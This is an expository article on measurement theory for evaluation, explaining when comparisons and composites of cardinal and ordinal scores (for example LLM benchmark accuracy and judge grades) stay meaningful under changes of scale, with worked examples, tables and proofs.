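# Combining cardinal and ordinal quality scores in one evaluation

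## Ordinal scores, cardinal scores and what makes a comparison meaningful

Evaluators often score the same systems in more than one way. A team that compares translation programs may count the sentences each program gets right and also ask readers to grade its output as fair, good or excellent. The count is on a cardinal scale, where the size of differences is meaningful, so 80 correct sentences exceed 70 by as much as 70 exceed 60. The grades are on an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. Excellent is better than good, but the scale doesn't specify by how much. Combining the two scores into a single figure for each program requires deciding how many correct sentences a step between grades is worth, and the winner can depend on that decision. The basic concepts for this problem come from measurement theory, which studies what numbers can represent. Social choice theory, which studies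 how to combine many rankings or valuations into one, addresses a closely related problem.

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine large language models on 35 sets of medical tasks. It scored the 22 sets with predefined answers using automatic measures such as accuracy, the share of answers that match the correct one. For the 13 sets that call for free text, three language models each graded every response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the mean of the nine grades became the response's score. All results were then put on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged, with each task set counting equally. On this average, o3-mini came first with 0.77, ahead of DeepSeek R1 with 0.75. On win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a model did at least as well as its rival, DeepSeek R1 led o3-mini by 66% to 64%. Both leads are small, but the average reflects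 the size of every margin, while the win rate reflects only which model was ahead.

Evaluators usually treat accuracy as cardinal because it is based on a count of correct answers, so each one adds the same amount and zero means there were none. A five-point grade is ordinal because grading doesn't ensure that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5. A rank is also ordinal, since the runner-up is second whether it trails the winner by a little or a lot. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on statistics in human–computer interaction, reports wide agreement that researchers should not analyse single survey items with ordered answers as if their numbers measured distances, and adds that researchers are often tempted to do so because the answers are in numerical form. The practice is routine in leaderboards for language models, according to *Accounting for Bias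 Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026).

However, a precise score is not always a cardinal one. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales*, report that several standard measures of search-engine quality give precise decimals that are not evenly spaced. A similar doubt applies to accuracy when it is used to measure more than the number of correct answers. For example, ten more correct answers may not reflect the same gain in ability at the bottom of the range as at the top.

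Two sets of scores can agree on order but differ widely in size. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) imagine a worker with paralegal experience who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A language model acting as judge gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge reproduces the worker's order perfectly, yet the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. Lyu and Thompson also compared 33 judge configurations with people experienced in the relevant occupations. Of these, 25 picked the worker's preferred response at least 60% of the time, counting a tie as half. But the share of responses that the 33 judges rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

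Lyu and Thompson also give the general reason, which is that multiplying all the scores within a task by a positive number and adding a constant preserves their order but can give the task any mean. A nine-point scale leaves less room for such shifts, but they still found over 7,000 pairs of tasks in which a judge matched the worker's order within both tasks while their mean scores moved in opposite directions between the tasks.

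### Four types of scale

The standard classification of scales comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its 19 members still disagreed, mainly over what "measurement" meant. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed to stop looking for a single meaning and to classify scales by their admissible transformations, which are the ways of changing a scale's numbers that keep all the information it carries. The more admissible transformations a scale has, the less information its numbers carry.

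| Scale | Admissible transformations | Everyday example | What every such renumbering keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one replacement of numbers | Numbers on football shirts | Which players are distinct |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Order and the ratios of differences |
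| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length in inches or feet | Order, ratios of differences and ratios of values |

Geologists rank minerals by which scratches which, so they could replace the hardness numbers 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 50 and 51 without losing any information. Temperature readings can be changed in far fewer ways without losing information. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, which moves the zero and changes the size of every degree by the same factor. If one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit, because the added constant cancels when we subtract temperatures and the multiplier cancels when we divide the differences. Length has a fixed zero, so we can change only the unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and length is measured on a ratio scale. These are the two types of cardinal scale.

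Each class of transformations in the table contains the class below it. Multiplying by a positive constant is one way of applying ax + b, which is one kind of increasing function. A conclusion that holds under every increasing function therefore also holds under any change of unit or zero, but one that holds under any change of unit or zero may not hold under every increasing function. Stevens turned this into a practical check. If one can add a constant to the values and the scale still serves its purpose, it is not a ratio scale. If one can also square or cube the values, it is not an interval scale either.

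Suppes and Zinnes (1963) formalized the scheme in *Basic Measurement Theory*. On their account, a scale consists of a set of objects with observable relations among them, a system of numbers with relations such as "greater than", and a rule that assigns numbers to objects so that the relations match. The scale type depends on how much the rule could vary and still produce a match. Readers therefore can't identify the scale type from the numbers alone. A column that reads 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 may hold shirt numbers, grades or counts of eggs, and readers can tell which only if they know how the numbers were produced.

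Suppes and Zinnes also classified counting as an absolute scale, which permits no renumbering, whereas Stevens had classified it as a ratio scale. The number of people in a room, for example, does not depend on a choice of unit. Accuracy, one count divided by another, is also absolute as long as it is read only as the share of correct answers. If an evaluator treats it as an amount of merit to compare with another kind of merit, the choice of unit matters again.

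### The test of meaningfulness

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under admissible transformations of every scale it involves. This definition separates statements about the world from statements that only reflect a choice of numbers. Suppose today's maximum temperature is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. "Today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, which makes it meaningless in this sense. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, so that comparison is meaningful.

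A statement can be meaningful but false. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, give the example "my weight is 1000 times what it was a year ago". This is false in kilograms, pounds and any other unit, and it is meaningful because changing the unit doesn't change whether it is true. They treat usefulness as a separate requirement that depends on the decision at hand.

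Roberts and colleagues cite the psychologist Joel Michell, who objected that calling statements "meaningless" invites people to ignore them, when they sometimes deserve attention. Suppes and Zinnes allowed that their condition for meaningfulness may be necessary but not sufficient. The argument for the test requires only the view, which measurement theorists broadly share, that invariance is desirable. Under invariance, a conclusion about the objects does not depend on which of several equally good numberings someone chose.

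Comparisons of mean grades can fail this test. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, retells an example by the mathematician Fred Roberts. Two groups of three people receive ratings on a five-point scale. The first group's ratings are 4, 4 and 4, the second's are 5, 4 and 1, and the first has the higher mean, 4 against 3.33. Roberts then recodes the five grades from lowest to highest as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200. The order of the grades has not changed, but the means are now 100 and 101, so the second group is ahead. If the five points carry only an order, the statement "the first group has the higher mean" is meaningless. The same problem affects *MedHELM*, including its win rate. On a free-text task set, a win means that one mean of 1-to-5 grades is at least as high as another, so the wins can depend on how the grades are coded.

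### Shared and independent scales

In the example of the two groups, both sets of ratings use the same scale, so anyone who recodes a 5 for one group must recode it the same way for the other. Two metrics of different kinds have independent scales, meaning that each can be renumbered separately, because nothing fixes how a unit of one relates to a unit of the other. The test is then far more demanding, since a comparison that uses both metrics must hold under every combination of separate renumberings.

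The effect can occur without an ordinal scale, for example when height and weight are added. One person is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, and another is 170 centimetres tall and weighs 78 kilograms. The first person has the larger total, 250 against 248. With height in metres, the totals are 71.8 and 79.7, and the second person has the larger one. So "the first has the larger sum" fails the test, even though height and weight are both ratio scales, the strongest of the four types.

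A little algebra locates the trouble. Let u stand for the first metric and v for the second, and let system i have a larger sum than system j. This means that i's lead on u exceeds j's lead on v:

uᵢ − uⱼ > vⱼ − vᵢ

Now replace u by au + b and v by cv + d, with a and c positive. The constants b and d drop out, and the condition becomes

a(uᵢ − uⱼ) > c(vⱼ − vᵢ)

The choice of zero points therefore doesn't affect the comparison, but the ratio of the two units, a to c, determines which system scores higher whenever the metrics favour different systems. If something fixes that ratio, the comparison of sums is meaningful. For example, sums of wages and bonuses can be compared because an accountant who converts one into euros also converts the other. Suppes and Zinnes make the same point about height and weight. Whether one can meaningfully add them depends less on the physical nature of bodies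 than on how free one is to renumber the two scales.

Putting two scores on a 100-point scale does not give them a common unit. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) has two language models grade automatically generated test items from 1 to 5, then multiplies the mean grade by 20 to report it on a 100-point scale. This makes the lowest possible score 20 and each grade step worth 20 points. Subtracting 1 and then multiplying by 25 would make the lowest score 0 and each step worth 25 points. Both conversions rank mean grades in the same order. But if the converted scores were averaged with accuracy percentages, one grade step would offset 20 percentage points of accuracy under the first conversion and 25 under the second.

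### A worked example with two codings

Four systems, A, B, C and D, each have an automatic score out of 100 and a grade from human readers. To combine these metrics into one number, called a composite score, an evaluator needs a coding, which is a choice of numbers to stand for the grades. The last two columns below show the equally weighted average of the automatic score and the coded grade under two codings. One codes fair, good and excellent as 0, 50 and 100, and the other codes them as 90, 95 and 100.

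| System | Automatic score | Human grade | Average, grades coded 0/50/100 | Average, grades coded 90/95/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Fair | 40 | 85 |
| B | 70 | Good | 60 | 82.5 |
| C | 60 | Excellent | 80 | 80 |
| D | 55 | Fair | 27.5 | 72.5 |

Under the first coding, C ranks first, followed by B and then A. The second coding reverses this order. Both codings preserve the order of the grades, and the readers' judgements are the same in both columns.

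The order reverses because nothing fixes how many points of automatic score a grade step is worth. The uncertain spacing of the grades is not the cause, since both codings space them evenly. Dividing the first coding by 10 and adding 90 gives the second, which is an admissible transformation of an interval scale. The reversal would therefore occur even if everyone agreed that the step from fair to good equals the step from good to excellent. With even spacing, the order is C, B, A if a step is worth more than 10 points and A, B, C if it is worth less, and all three tie at exactly 10.

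If the grades are only ordinal, the gaps between them need not be equal, and any of the six orders of A, B and C is possible. Let p be the number of points between fair and good, and q the number between good and excellent. B overtakes A when p exceeds 10, C overtakes B when q exceeds 10, and C overtakes A when p + q exceeds 20. For example, coding fair, good and excellent as 0, 95 and 100 puts B first with 82.5, followed by C with 80 and A with 40, an order that no evenly spaced coding can produce.

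Giving the two scores equal weight does not settle how much each one counts, because the effect of a weight depends on the unit of the score. For example, the second coding produces the same order as the first if the grade gets ten times the weight of the automatic score. Anyone who chooses equal weights therefore also needs to justify the coding. Coding the grades as 0/50/100 makes the distance from fair to excellent equal to the distance from no correct answers to all of them. That is a substantial claim about the worth of the grades, and using the full range is not enough to justify it.

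System D, by contrast, comes last under any increasing coding of the grades. It has the lowest automatic score, and no system has a lower grade, so each of the other three dominates it, meaning that each is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A's average exceeds D's by 12.5, because the two share a grade and differ by 25 points on the automatic score. B leads D by 7.5 plus half the distance from fair to good, and C leads D by 2.5 plus half the distance from fair to excellent. Both distances are positive under any increasing coding. D also stays last if the weights are unequal, provided both are positive, or if the automatic score undergoes an increasing transformation.

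"D has the lowest average" is therefore meaningful, but "C has a higher average than A" is not, even though both use the same arithmetic. As Suppes and Zinnes insisted, whether an operation is admissible depends on the whole statement in which it occurs, not on the scale type alone. The size of D's deficit, unlike its rank, still depends on the coding. D trails C by 52.5 points in one column of the table and by 7.5 in the other.

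For A, B and C, where no system dominates another, people have proposed different remedies. The strictest is to accept only comparisons that hold under every admissible renumbering, which leaves D last and the other three unordered. Defenders of averaging consider a composite score legitimate if the evaluator states what each grade is worth. Others turn every metric into a ranking and average the positions, so the grades need no coding. Some evaluators instead convert rankings into numbers, such as Elo ratings (strengths estimated from wins and losses), and average these with the other scores. A statistician may treat score and grade as imperfect measures of one underlying quality and estimate that quality with a model. Evaluators can also keep the two columns separate and let whoever chooses a system weigh them for their own purpose.

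## Which statistics survive a change of scale

The strict view accepts only conclusions that hold under every admissible renumbering of the grades. Its main argument is that if recoding the grades changes a conclusion, that conclusion reflects the coding rather than the systems, because the readers' judgements have stayed the same.

Even a small change in the coding can change a conclusion. Grabisch (2008), in *How to score alternatives when criteria are scored on an ordinal scale*, gives three students grades in three subjects, on a scale that runs from α (excellent) through β, γ and δ to ε (dreadful). Four similar codings produce four different orders:

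| Coding of α/β/γ/δ/ε | Average of a (α, γ, γ) | Average of b (β, β, β) | Average of c (δ, β, α) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/7.5/5/2.5/0 | 6.67 | 7.5 | 6.67 | b first, a and c tied |
| 10/7/5/2/0 | 6.67 | 7 | 6.33 | b, a, c |
| 10/6/5/2/0 | 6.67 | 6 | 6 | a first, b and c tied |
| 10/6/4/2/0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | All tied |

Stevens used invariance to decide which statistics suit a scale. The case in the middle of a distribution stays in the middle under any increasing function, so he allowed the median for ordinal scales. A case at the mean stays at the mean only under transformations of the form ax + b, so he required an interval scale for the mean. He was less strict than some of his followers, conceding that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results" and that outlawing the practice would probably serve no good purpose. But he warned that such means are in error to the extent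 that the steps between grades are unequal.

Fred Roberts took the same position in 1994, describing assertions that fail the test as "just artifacts of the particular version of the scale" (quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*). Roberts and colleagues apply the test to index numbers that guide public decisions, such as body mass and air pollution indices, where a meaningless conclusion can mislead people who act on it.

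### Calculating a statistic and comparing two of its values

The table below combines Stevens's 1946 list with his longer 1959 list, which Wright reproduces in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* (1997). Each scale also allows the statistics in the rows above it.

| Scale | Statistics that become admissible | A comparison that they support |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Counts, mode | Wrong units are the most common type of error |
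| Ordinal | Median, percentiles | A's median grade is higher than B's |
| Interval | Mean, standard deviation | The mean temperature rose twice as much in May as in June |
| Ratio | Geometric mean, ratios of values | A's mean response time is half of B's |

The value of an admissible statistic can still change when the scale does. In Roberts's example of two groups with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5, 4, 1, both medians are 4, and after his recoding both are 100. The medians remain tied, whereas the same recoding reversed the order of the means. On an interval scale, the means also keep their order, because if every value x becomes ax + b, with a positive, every mean m becomes am + b.

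A ratio of two means needs a ratio scale, just as a ratio of two temperatures does. So does the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* calls it meaningless for temperatures in Fahrenheit. For example, the geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3, which is lower than the geometric mean of 4 and 4, which is 4. If the zero point shifts so that every value rises by 10, the first pair has the higher geometric mean, about 14.5 compared with 14.

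An evaluator can still calculate a mean grade. According to Mayo-Wilson, in *Measured Inference* (2025), Marcus-Roberts and Roberts place no restriction on which statistics one may calculate in *Meaningless Statistics* (1987). They hold only that meaningless hypotheses are of no scientific interest. Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a chief executive who asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. The men average 3.2 and the women 2.1, a statistically significant difference. The test supports a conclusion about the ratings, but the claim that men are more satisfied mentions no numbers and needs further assumptions about how the ratings relate to attitudes.

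Differences in accuracy can likewise misrepresent differences in ability. Mayo-Wilson retells an argument by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus about two groups who memorize letters and recall them at two later times. The chance of correct recall falls by 0.25 in the first group and by 0.08 in the second. If recall is a curved function of memory strength, strength may have fallen by only 0.2 in the first group and by 0.3 in the second, so the group that lost less accuracy may have lost more memory. Differences in accuracy reliably indicate differences in ability only if accuracy is a linear function of ability. In 1959, Stevens listed raw test scores as an example of an ordinal scale.

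Some differences between mean grades do hold under every coding. Let c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on be the numbers for the grades, from lowest to highest, and let S₂ be the share of answers with the second grade or higher, S₃ the share with the third grade or higher, and so on. Then

mean = c₁ + (c₂ − c₁)S₂ + (c₃ − c₂)S₃ + …

A coding can make each step, such as c₂ − c₁, any positive size. Suppose the share of scores at or above each grade is at least as large for system A as for B, and larger for at least one grade. Then A has the higher mean under any increasing coding. Statisticians call this condition stochastic dominance. If A has the larger share at one grade and B at another, some codings favour A and others favour B. In Roberts's example, everyone in the first group has at least a 4, compared with two out of three in the second, but only the second group has a 5. His recoding stretches the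 step from 4 to 5, which gives the second group the higher mean.

### Why the median passes

Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, show with two pairs of values that means cannot be meaningfully compared on an ordinal scale. The mean of 3 and 5 is 4, which is lower than 4.5, the mean of 1 and 8. Recoding only 3 as 4 and 5 as 7 keeps the four values in the same order but raises the first pair's mean to 5.5, above the second pair's 4.5.

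They also determine which functions could replace the mean when all values share one ordinal scale. Three properties seem reasonable for an average:

- It is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which reader gave which grade.
- It is idempotent, so if all the grades are the same, the result is that grade.
- It is continuous, so a small change in one value never makes the result jump. With a limited set of grades, this means that moving one reader's grade by one step moves the result by at most one step.

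The order statistics are the only functions that have these properties and also give meaningful comparisons. An order statistic is the value at a fixed position after sorting, such as the lowest, second lowest, median or highest. Marichal and Mesiar credit Orlov (1981) with the first proof, which was of a slightly stronger version.

Arithmetic is ruled out because recoding the scores can break ties. Suppose a function combines 3 and 5 into 4. By idempotence it also combines 4 and 4 into 4, so the two pairs tie. Now recode 4 as 4.5 and leave 3 and 5 unchanged. The first pair still gives 4, but the second gives 4.5, so the pairs no longer tie. The same happens with any result that is not one of the inputs, so the function must always return one of them. Invariance and symmetry then require it to return the value at the same rank in every set of distinct values, and continuity extends this to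 sets with ties.

The mode also gives meaningful comparisons, but it isn't continuous. If the grades are 1, 1, 4, 5 and 5, and ties go to the lower grade, the mode is 1. Raising the 4 to a 5 changes the mode to 5. The median is the only order statistic for which reversing the scale reverses the result.

Marichal and Mesiar define the median only for an odd number of values. With an even number, the usual practice is to average the middle two, which makes the result depend on the scale again. The median of two values is then their mean, so the example of 3 and 5 against 1 and 8 applies here too. Stevens objected to calculating percentiles by interpolating within a grade for the same reason. An evaluator can avoid averaging by always taking the lower of the two middle grades.

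The median is robust to recoding, but it can only return grades that are on the scale, so many systems will tie. In Grabisch's example, b and c both have a median of β and a has a median of γ, whatever the coding. Grabisch also shows that a scale can have too few grades to express someone's preferences. Suppose a teacher ranks three students by their grades in two subjects, with (5, 5) first, then (5, 4), then (4, 5), because the first subject matters more. If each overall grade must lie within the range of the student's own grades, only 4 and 5 are available for three different levels. Grabisch solves this by adding a grade between 4 and 5. Reporting the share of answers that reach each grade loses less information than the median, and recoding doesn't affect these shares because they are based on counts.

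Collecting more ordinal ratings doesn't make their mean valid. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* cites critics in several disciplines who argue that averaging ordinal data cannot produce values on an interval scale. Order statistics require a shared scale, since sorting a style grade and an accuracy percentage together assumes a relation between them. Far fewer statistics survive a change of scale when each metric has its own ordinal scale.

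### Correlations between two metrics

A correlation can relate metrics on independent scales because it measures how far high values on one go with high values on the other, without adding the two together. Pearson correlation uses each value's distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation, so it stays the same if either metric x is replaced by ax + b with a positive. Spearman correlation applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the values. Kendall correlation counts the pairs of systems that both metrics put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders and, in its simplest version, divides by the total number of pairs. Any increasing transformation of either metric leaves the Spearman and Kendall correlations unchanged.

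The table below gives the correlations between automatic score and grade for systems A to D from the earlier worked example, under three codings of fair, good and excellent.

| Grade coding | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/50/100 | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| 90/95/100 | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| 0/95/100 | −0.14 | −0.11 | −0.17 |

The first two codings ranked A, B and C in opposite orders by average, yet all three correlations are the same under both. Only the uneven third coding changes the Pearson correlation. But a correlation only describes how the metrics are related and does not show which system is best.

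In 1946 Stevens listed rank correlation under interval scales, because it "assumes equal intervals between successive ranks", but in 1959 he listed it under ordinal scales. The later classification passes the invariance test, since order-preserving recoding never changes a rank. The earlier objection still partly applies to Spearman's coefficient, which treats the gap between first and third place as equal to the gap between eighth and tenth. Kendall's coefficient avoids the objection because it uses only the order within each pair.

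Rank correlations can also hide differences that matter. *Rating the Raters* (2026) built a hate speech scale from language models' ratings and compared it with one built from human ratings. Comments' scores on the two scales had a Spearman correlation of 0.916, so the scales order the comments similarly, but a given score may still mean different things on each. In Lyu and Thompson's example, all three correlations equal 1 even though the judge is more severe than the worker.

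*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore measures agreement between language models and 12 human annotators on the scores themselves. One of its statistics is the average absolute difference between the model's and the humans' scores, divided by the range of the scale. For the worker and the judge, whose grades always differ by 4 on a scale from 1 to 9, this would be 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. The statistic detects the judge's severity, but it assumes equal steps between grades. The share of summaries with identical grades, which is zero here, can be used without that assumption.

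### Significance tests

A significance test estimates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For paired data, in which two systems answer the same questions, the sign test counts the questions on which each system has the higher grade, ignores ties and compares the split with what coin tosses would give. The Mann–Whitney test, which suits separate sets of answers, compares every answer from one system with every answer from the other and counts how often each has the higher grade. Both tests use only the order of the grades, so their p-values are the same under every increasing coding.

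The Wilcoxon signed-rank test resembles the sign test but also requires that the differences between scores can be ranked by size. As *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017) describes it, the analyst subtracts one score from the other in each pair, ranks the differences by absolute size, restores their signs and adds up the signed ranks. Suppose X beats Y by 5 to 4 on one question and loses by 1 to 3 on another. The differences and their signed ranks are both +1 and −2, so the sum is −1, which favours Y. If 5 becomes 10 and the other grades stay the same, the differences are +6 and −2, the signed ranks are +2 and −1, and the sum is +1, which favours X. In the sign test, each system has one win under both codings.

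*Multiplication-Combination Tests for Incomplete Paired Data* (2018) concludes that the signed-rank test is "no test for ordinal data". But the test doesn't need a full interval scale. As *Time for a change* (2016) explains, it uses the order of the differences but ignores their exact size. Textbooks disagree about which scale the test requires. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, reviewed 25 of them, including ten with tables or decision trees for choosing a test. Most of those that tie the choice to scale type recommend the signed-rank test for ordinal data. One book requires interval data, and another requires an "ordered metric" scale, which lies between ordinal and interval.

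Kornbrot proposed a fix in 1990, and *Kornbrot's Rank Difference Test* (Klamer, 2025) presents a software implementation. The analyst first ranks all the scores from both systems together and then applies the signed-rank test to those ranks. In the example, the grades 1, 3, 4 and 5 become ranks 1 to 4, so X leads by one rank on the first question and trails by one on the second, which is a tie under both codings. Klamer describes the method as more powerful than the sign test, meaning more likely to detect a real difference. However, the gap between two ranks depends on which other grades are in the data, as it does with Spearman correlation.

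Whether data follow a bell-shaped normal distribution is separate from their scale type. Urbano points out that the t-test, a standard test for a difference between means, only requires the mean of the scores to be approximately normal, which large samples usually ensure. The scores themselves don't have to be normally distributed, though this is often thought to be a requirement. A t-test on grades coded as numbers can therefore be statistically sound and still support a conclusion that a different coding would reverse.

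### Sentences from an evaluation report

The verdicts below assume that all systems are graded on the same ordinal scale, that the automatic score is the percentage of correct answers, and that nothing relates a grade step to a percentage point. A statement judged meaningful may still be false.

| Sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "B's median grade is higher than A's." | Meaningful | Recoding keeps the order of the medians, as long as both are grades on the scale. |
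| "Readers graded 70% of B's answers good or better, against 60% of A's." | Meaningful | Both figures are shares of a count. |
| "B's mean grade is higher than A's." | Meaningless, unless one system's grades stochastically dominate the other's | Without dominance, some codings favour A and others favour B. |
| "B's mean grade is 10% higher than A's." | Meaningless | The percentage depends on the zero point of the coding, even if the steps are equal. |
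| "With fair, good and excellent coded as 1, 2 and 3, B's mean is 2.4 and A's is 2.1." | Meaningful | The sentence specifies its coding. It doesn't establish that B's answers are better. |
| "The update added twice as many percentage points to A's automatic score as to B's." | Meaningful | It compares changes in the share of correct answers. |
| "The update improved A's ability twice as much as B's." | Meaningless if the score only orders systems by ability | An increasing transformation can change the ratio of two improvements. |
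| "The automatic score and the median grade order the systems similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.8." | Meaningful | Recoding either metric leaves the order of every pair unchanged. |
| "A leads B by more on the automatic score than B leads A on the grades." | Meaningless | It compares gaps on independent scales. |
| "B's grades are significantly higher on a signed-rank test." | Meaningless if a recoding changes the verdict | Recoding can change which differences are largest, and so the p-value. |

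## What can be merged when each metric keeps its own scale

Order statistics such as the median or the minimum suit several grades on one scale, but not metrics on independent scales, because an admissible change to one scale can reverse the ranking. Suppose an evaluator gives each system the lower of its two scores. System P scores 2 on the first metric and 7 on the second, so it gets 2. System Q scores 4 and 3, so it gets 3 and ranks higher. If the evaluator then adds 10 to every value of the first metric, which is admissible on an ordinal or interval scale, P gets 7 and Q still gets 3, so P ranks higher.

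A composite score that multiplies powers of the metrics avoids such reversals when the metrics have positive values on ratio scales. When the metrics are on independent ordinal or interval scales, a continuous composite avoids them only if it depends on just one metric.

### One equation for all composites

The method goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who argued in 1959 that the scale types of variables greatly restrict the scientific laws that can relate them. As Marichal and Mesiar explain his principle, admissible transformations of the inputs must lead to an admissible transformation of the output. If F is the composite and the metrics have independent scales, this means

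F(φ₁(x₁), …, φₙ(xₙ)) = ψ(F(x₁, …, xₙ))

Each φ is an admissible renumbering of one metric, and the evaluator may choose them separately. ψ renumbers the composite. It may depend on the φs but must be the same for all systems. The product of height and weight satisfies the equation, because a change from centimetres to metres divides everyone's product by 100. The sum doesn't, because in the earlier example the same change reversed the order of two people's totals, which no increasing function can do.

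For two metrics on positive ratio scales, the solution takes only a few lines. If we multiply one metric by r and the other by s, the composite may change only by a factor K that depends on r and s:

F(rx, sy) = K(r, s) F(x, y)

Setting x and y to 1 shows that K(r, s) is F(r, s) divided by F(1, 1). Let G be F divided by F(1, 1). The equation becomes

G(rx, sy) = G(r, s) G(x, y)

It follows that G(x, y) = G(x, 1) G(1, y), so the composite is a function of x times a function of y. Each of these functions turns products into products, and the only continuous functions that do so are powers. The composite is therefore

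F(x, y) = a xᶜ yᵈ

In Marichal and Mesiar's general version, F is a positive constant a times the product of the metrics, each raised to its own fixed power. If F must also return x when every metric equals x, then a is 1 and the exponents add up to 1. F is then a weighted geometric mean, as long as no exponent is negative. If F must also treat all metrics alike, the exponents are equal and F is the ordinary geometric mean. Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, studied many combinations of scale types and conditions for merging numerical judgements. In many cases the arithmetic mean was the only function that met the conditions, and in even more cases the geometric mean was.

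Interval scales are more restrictive because the zero can also move. Moving it can reverse the order of two products, as it did for the geometric means of 1 and 9 and of 4 and 4. Sums also fail, because the two units can change separately. *Functional equations stemming from 'scientific laws'* (Candeal, 2023) recounts that Aczél, Roberts and Rosenbaum solved Luce's equation for independent interval scales without assuming continuity. The solutions have the form αx + β, where x is a single metric.

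Independent ordinal scales permit even more renumberings, so they cannot allow more composites whose comparisons are meaningful. On these scales, a continuous composite with meaningful comparisons is either constant or a strictly increasing or decreasing function of one metric. Kim obtained this result in work on possible scientific laws. Marichal and Mesiar include it in their catalogue of solutions and call a composite that returns one metric a dictatorial aggregation.

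### A proof for two metrics

The restriction remains even if an evaluator wants only to rank the systems, without a composite number. The short proof for two metrics assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive and that the order of two systems depends only on their own values. It also assumes that a system better on both metrics ranks higher (weak Pareto) and that separate admissible recodings of the two metrics leave the ranking unchanged (invariance).

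Take systems A and B from the earlier example, and code fair, good and excellent as 1, 2 and 3. A has an automatic score of 80 and a grade of 1, and B has 70 and 2. Suppose they tie because B's better grade exactly offsets A's better automatic score. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Recode the automatic score by x → 0.5x + 40, which leaves 80 unchanged and moves 70 to 75. Recode the grade by x → 2x − 1, which leaves 1 unchanged and moves 2 to 3. A is still at (80, 1), but B has moved from (70, 2) to (75, 3).
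2. By invariance, A still ties with B. So (80, 1) ties with both (70, 2) and (75, 3), and by transitivity these two tie with each other.
3. But (75, 3) is higher than (70, 2) on both metrics, so by weak Pareto it must rank higher.

The tie is therefore impossible. Strong Pareto requires a system to rank above any system it dominates. An evaluator who accepts this condition can recode the grade alone, because (70, 3) already dominates (70, 2).

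Both recodings have the form ax + b, so the proof holds when both metrics are on interval scales. As with averages, the obstacle is the lack of a common unit, not the spacing of the grades.

Since A and B cannot tie, one must rank above the other. Suppose A ranks higher. In any other pair where one system has the higher automatic score and the other has the higher grade, some recoding of the form ax + b maps 80 and 70 to the pair's automatic scores, and another maps 1 and 2 to its grades. By invariance, the system with the higher automatic score must rank higher in that pair too. For example, x → 0.01x + 79.2 leaves 80 unchanged and moves 70 to 79.9, so a system with 80 and a fair grade must rank above one with 79.9 and an excellent grade. If B ranks above A instead, the same argument shows that the system with the higher grade must rank higher in every such pair.

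If the ordering must also be continuous, the other metric can't even break ties. Continuity means that a system ranked above another stays above it after any small enough change to their values. Suppose the automatic score decides the ranking, and two systems both score 80, one graded excellent and the other fair. The excellent system can't rank higher, because any gain in the fair system's score, however small, would put the fair system ahead, which continuity rules out. The fair system can't rank higher either, because a tiny gain in the excellent system's score would make it better on both metrics. The two must therefore tie, so the grade has no influence on the ranking.

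### Why positive ratio scales escape

The proof depends on changing one system's value while the other's stays fixed. A change of unit on a ratio scale can't do this when the values are positive. If A has 9 and B has 6, a change of unit that doubles B's value also doubles A's, so A still has 1.5 times as much as B. This ratio is the same in every unit, and because it is a pure number, an evaluator can compare it with a ratio on another metric.

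Evaluators commonly make a mistake with ratio scales when they report scores relative to a reference system. Suppose system X completes 10 tasks per minute on one test and 40 on another, and system Y completes 20 on each.

| Reference system | X's relative scores | Y's relative scores | Arithmetic means | Geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.5 and 2 | 1 and 1 | X 1.25, Y 1 | X 1, Y 1 |
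| X | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0.5 | X 1, Y 1.25 | X 1, Y 1 |

The arithmetic mean favours whichever system is not the reference, whereas the geometric mean gives a tie with either reference. *Determining merged relative scores* also reports several results favouring geometric means for this purpose.

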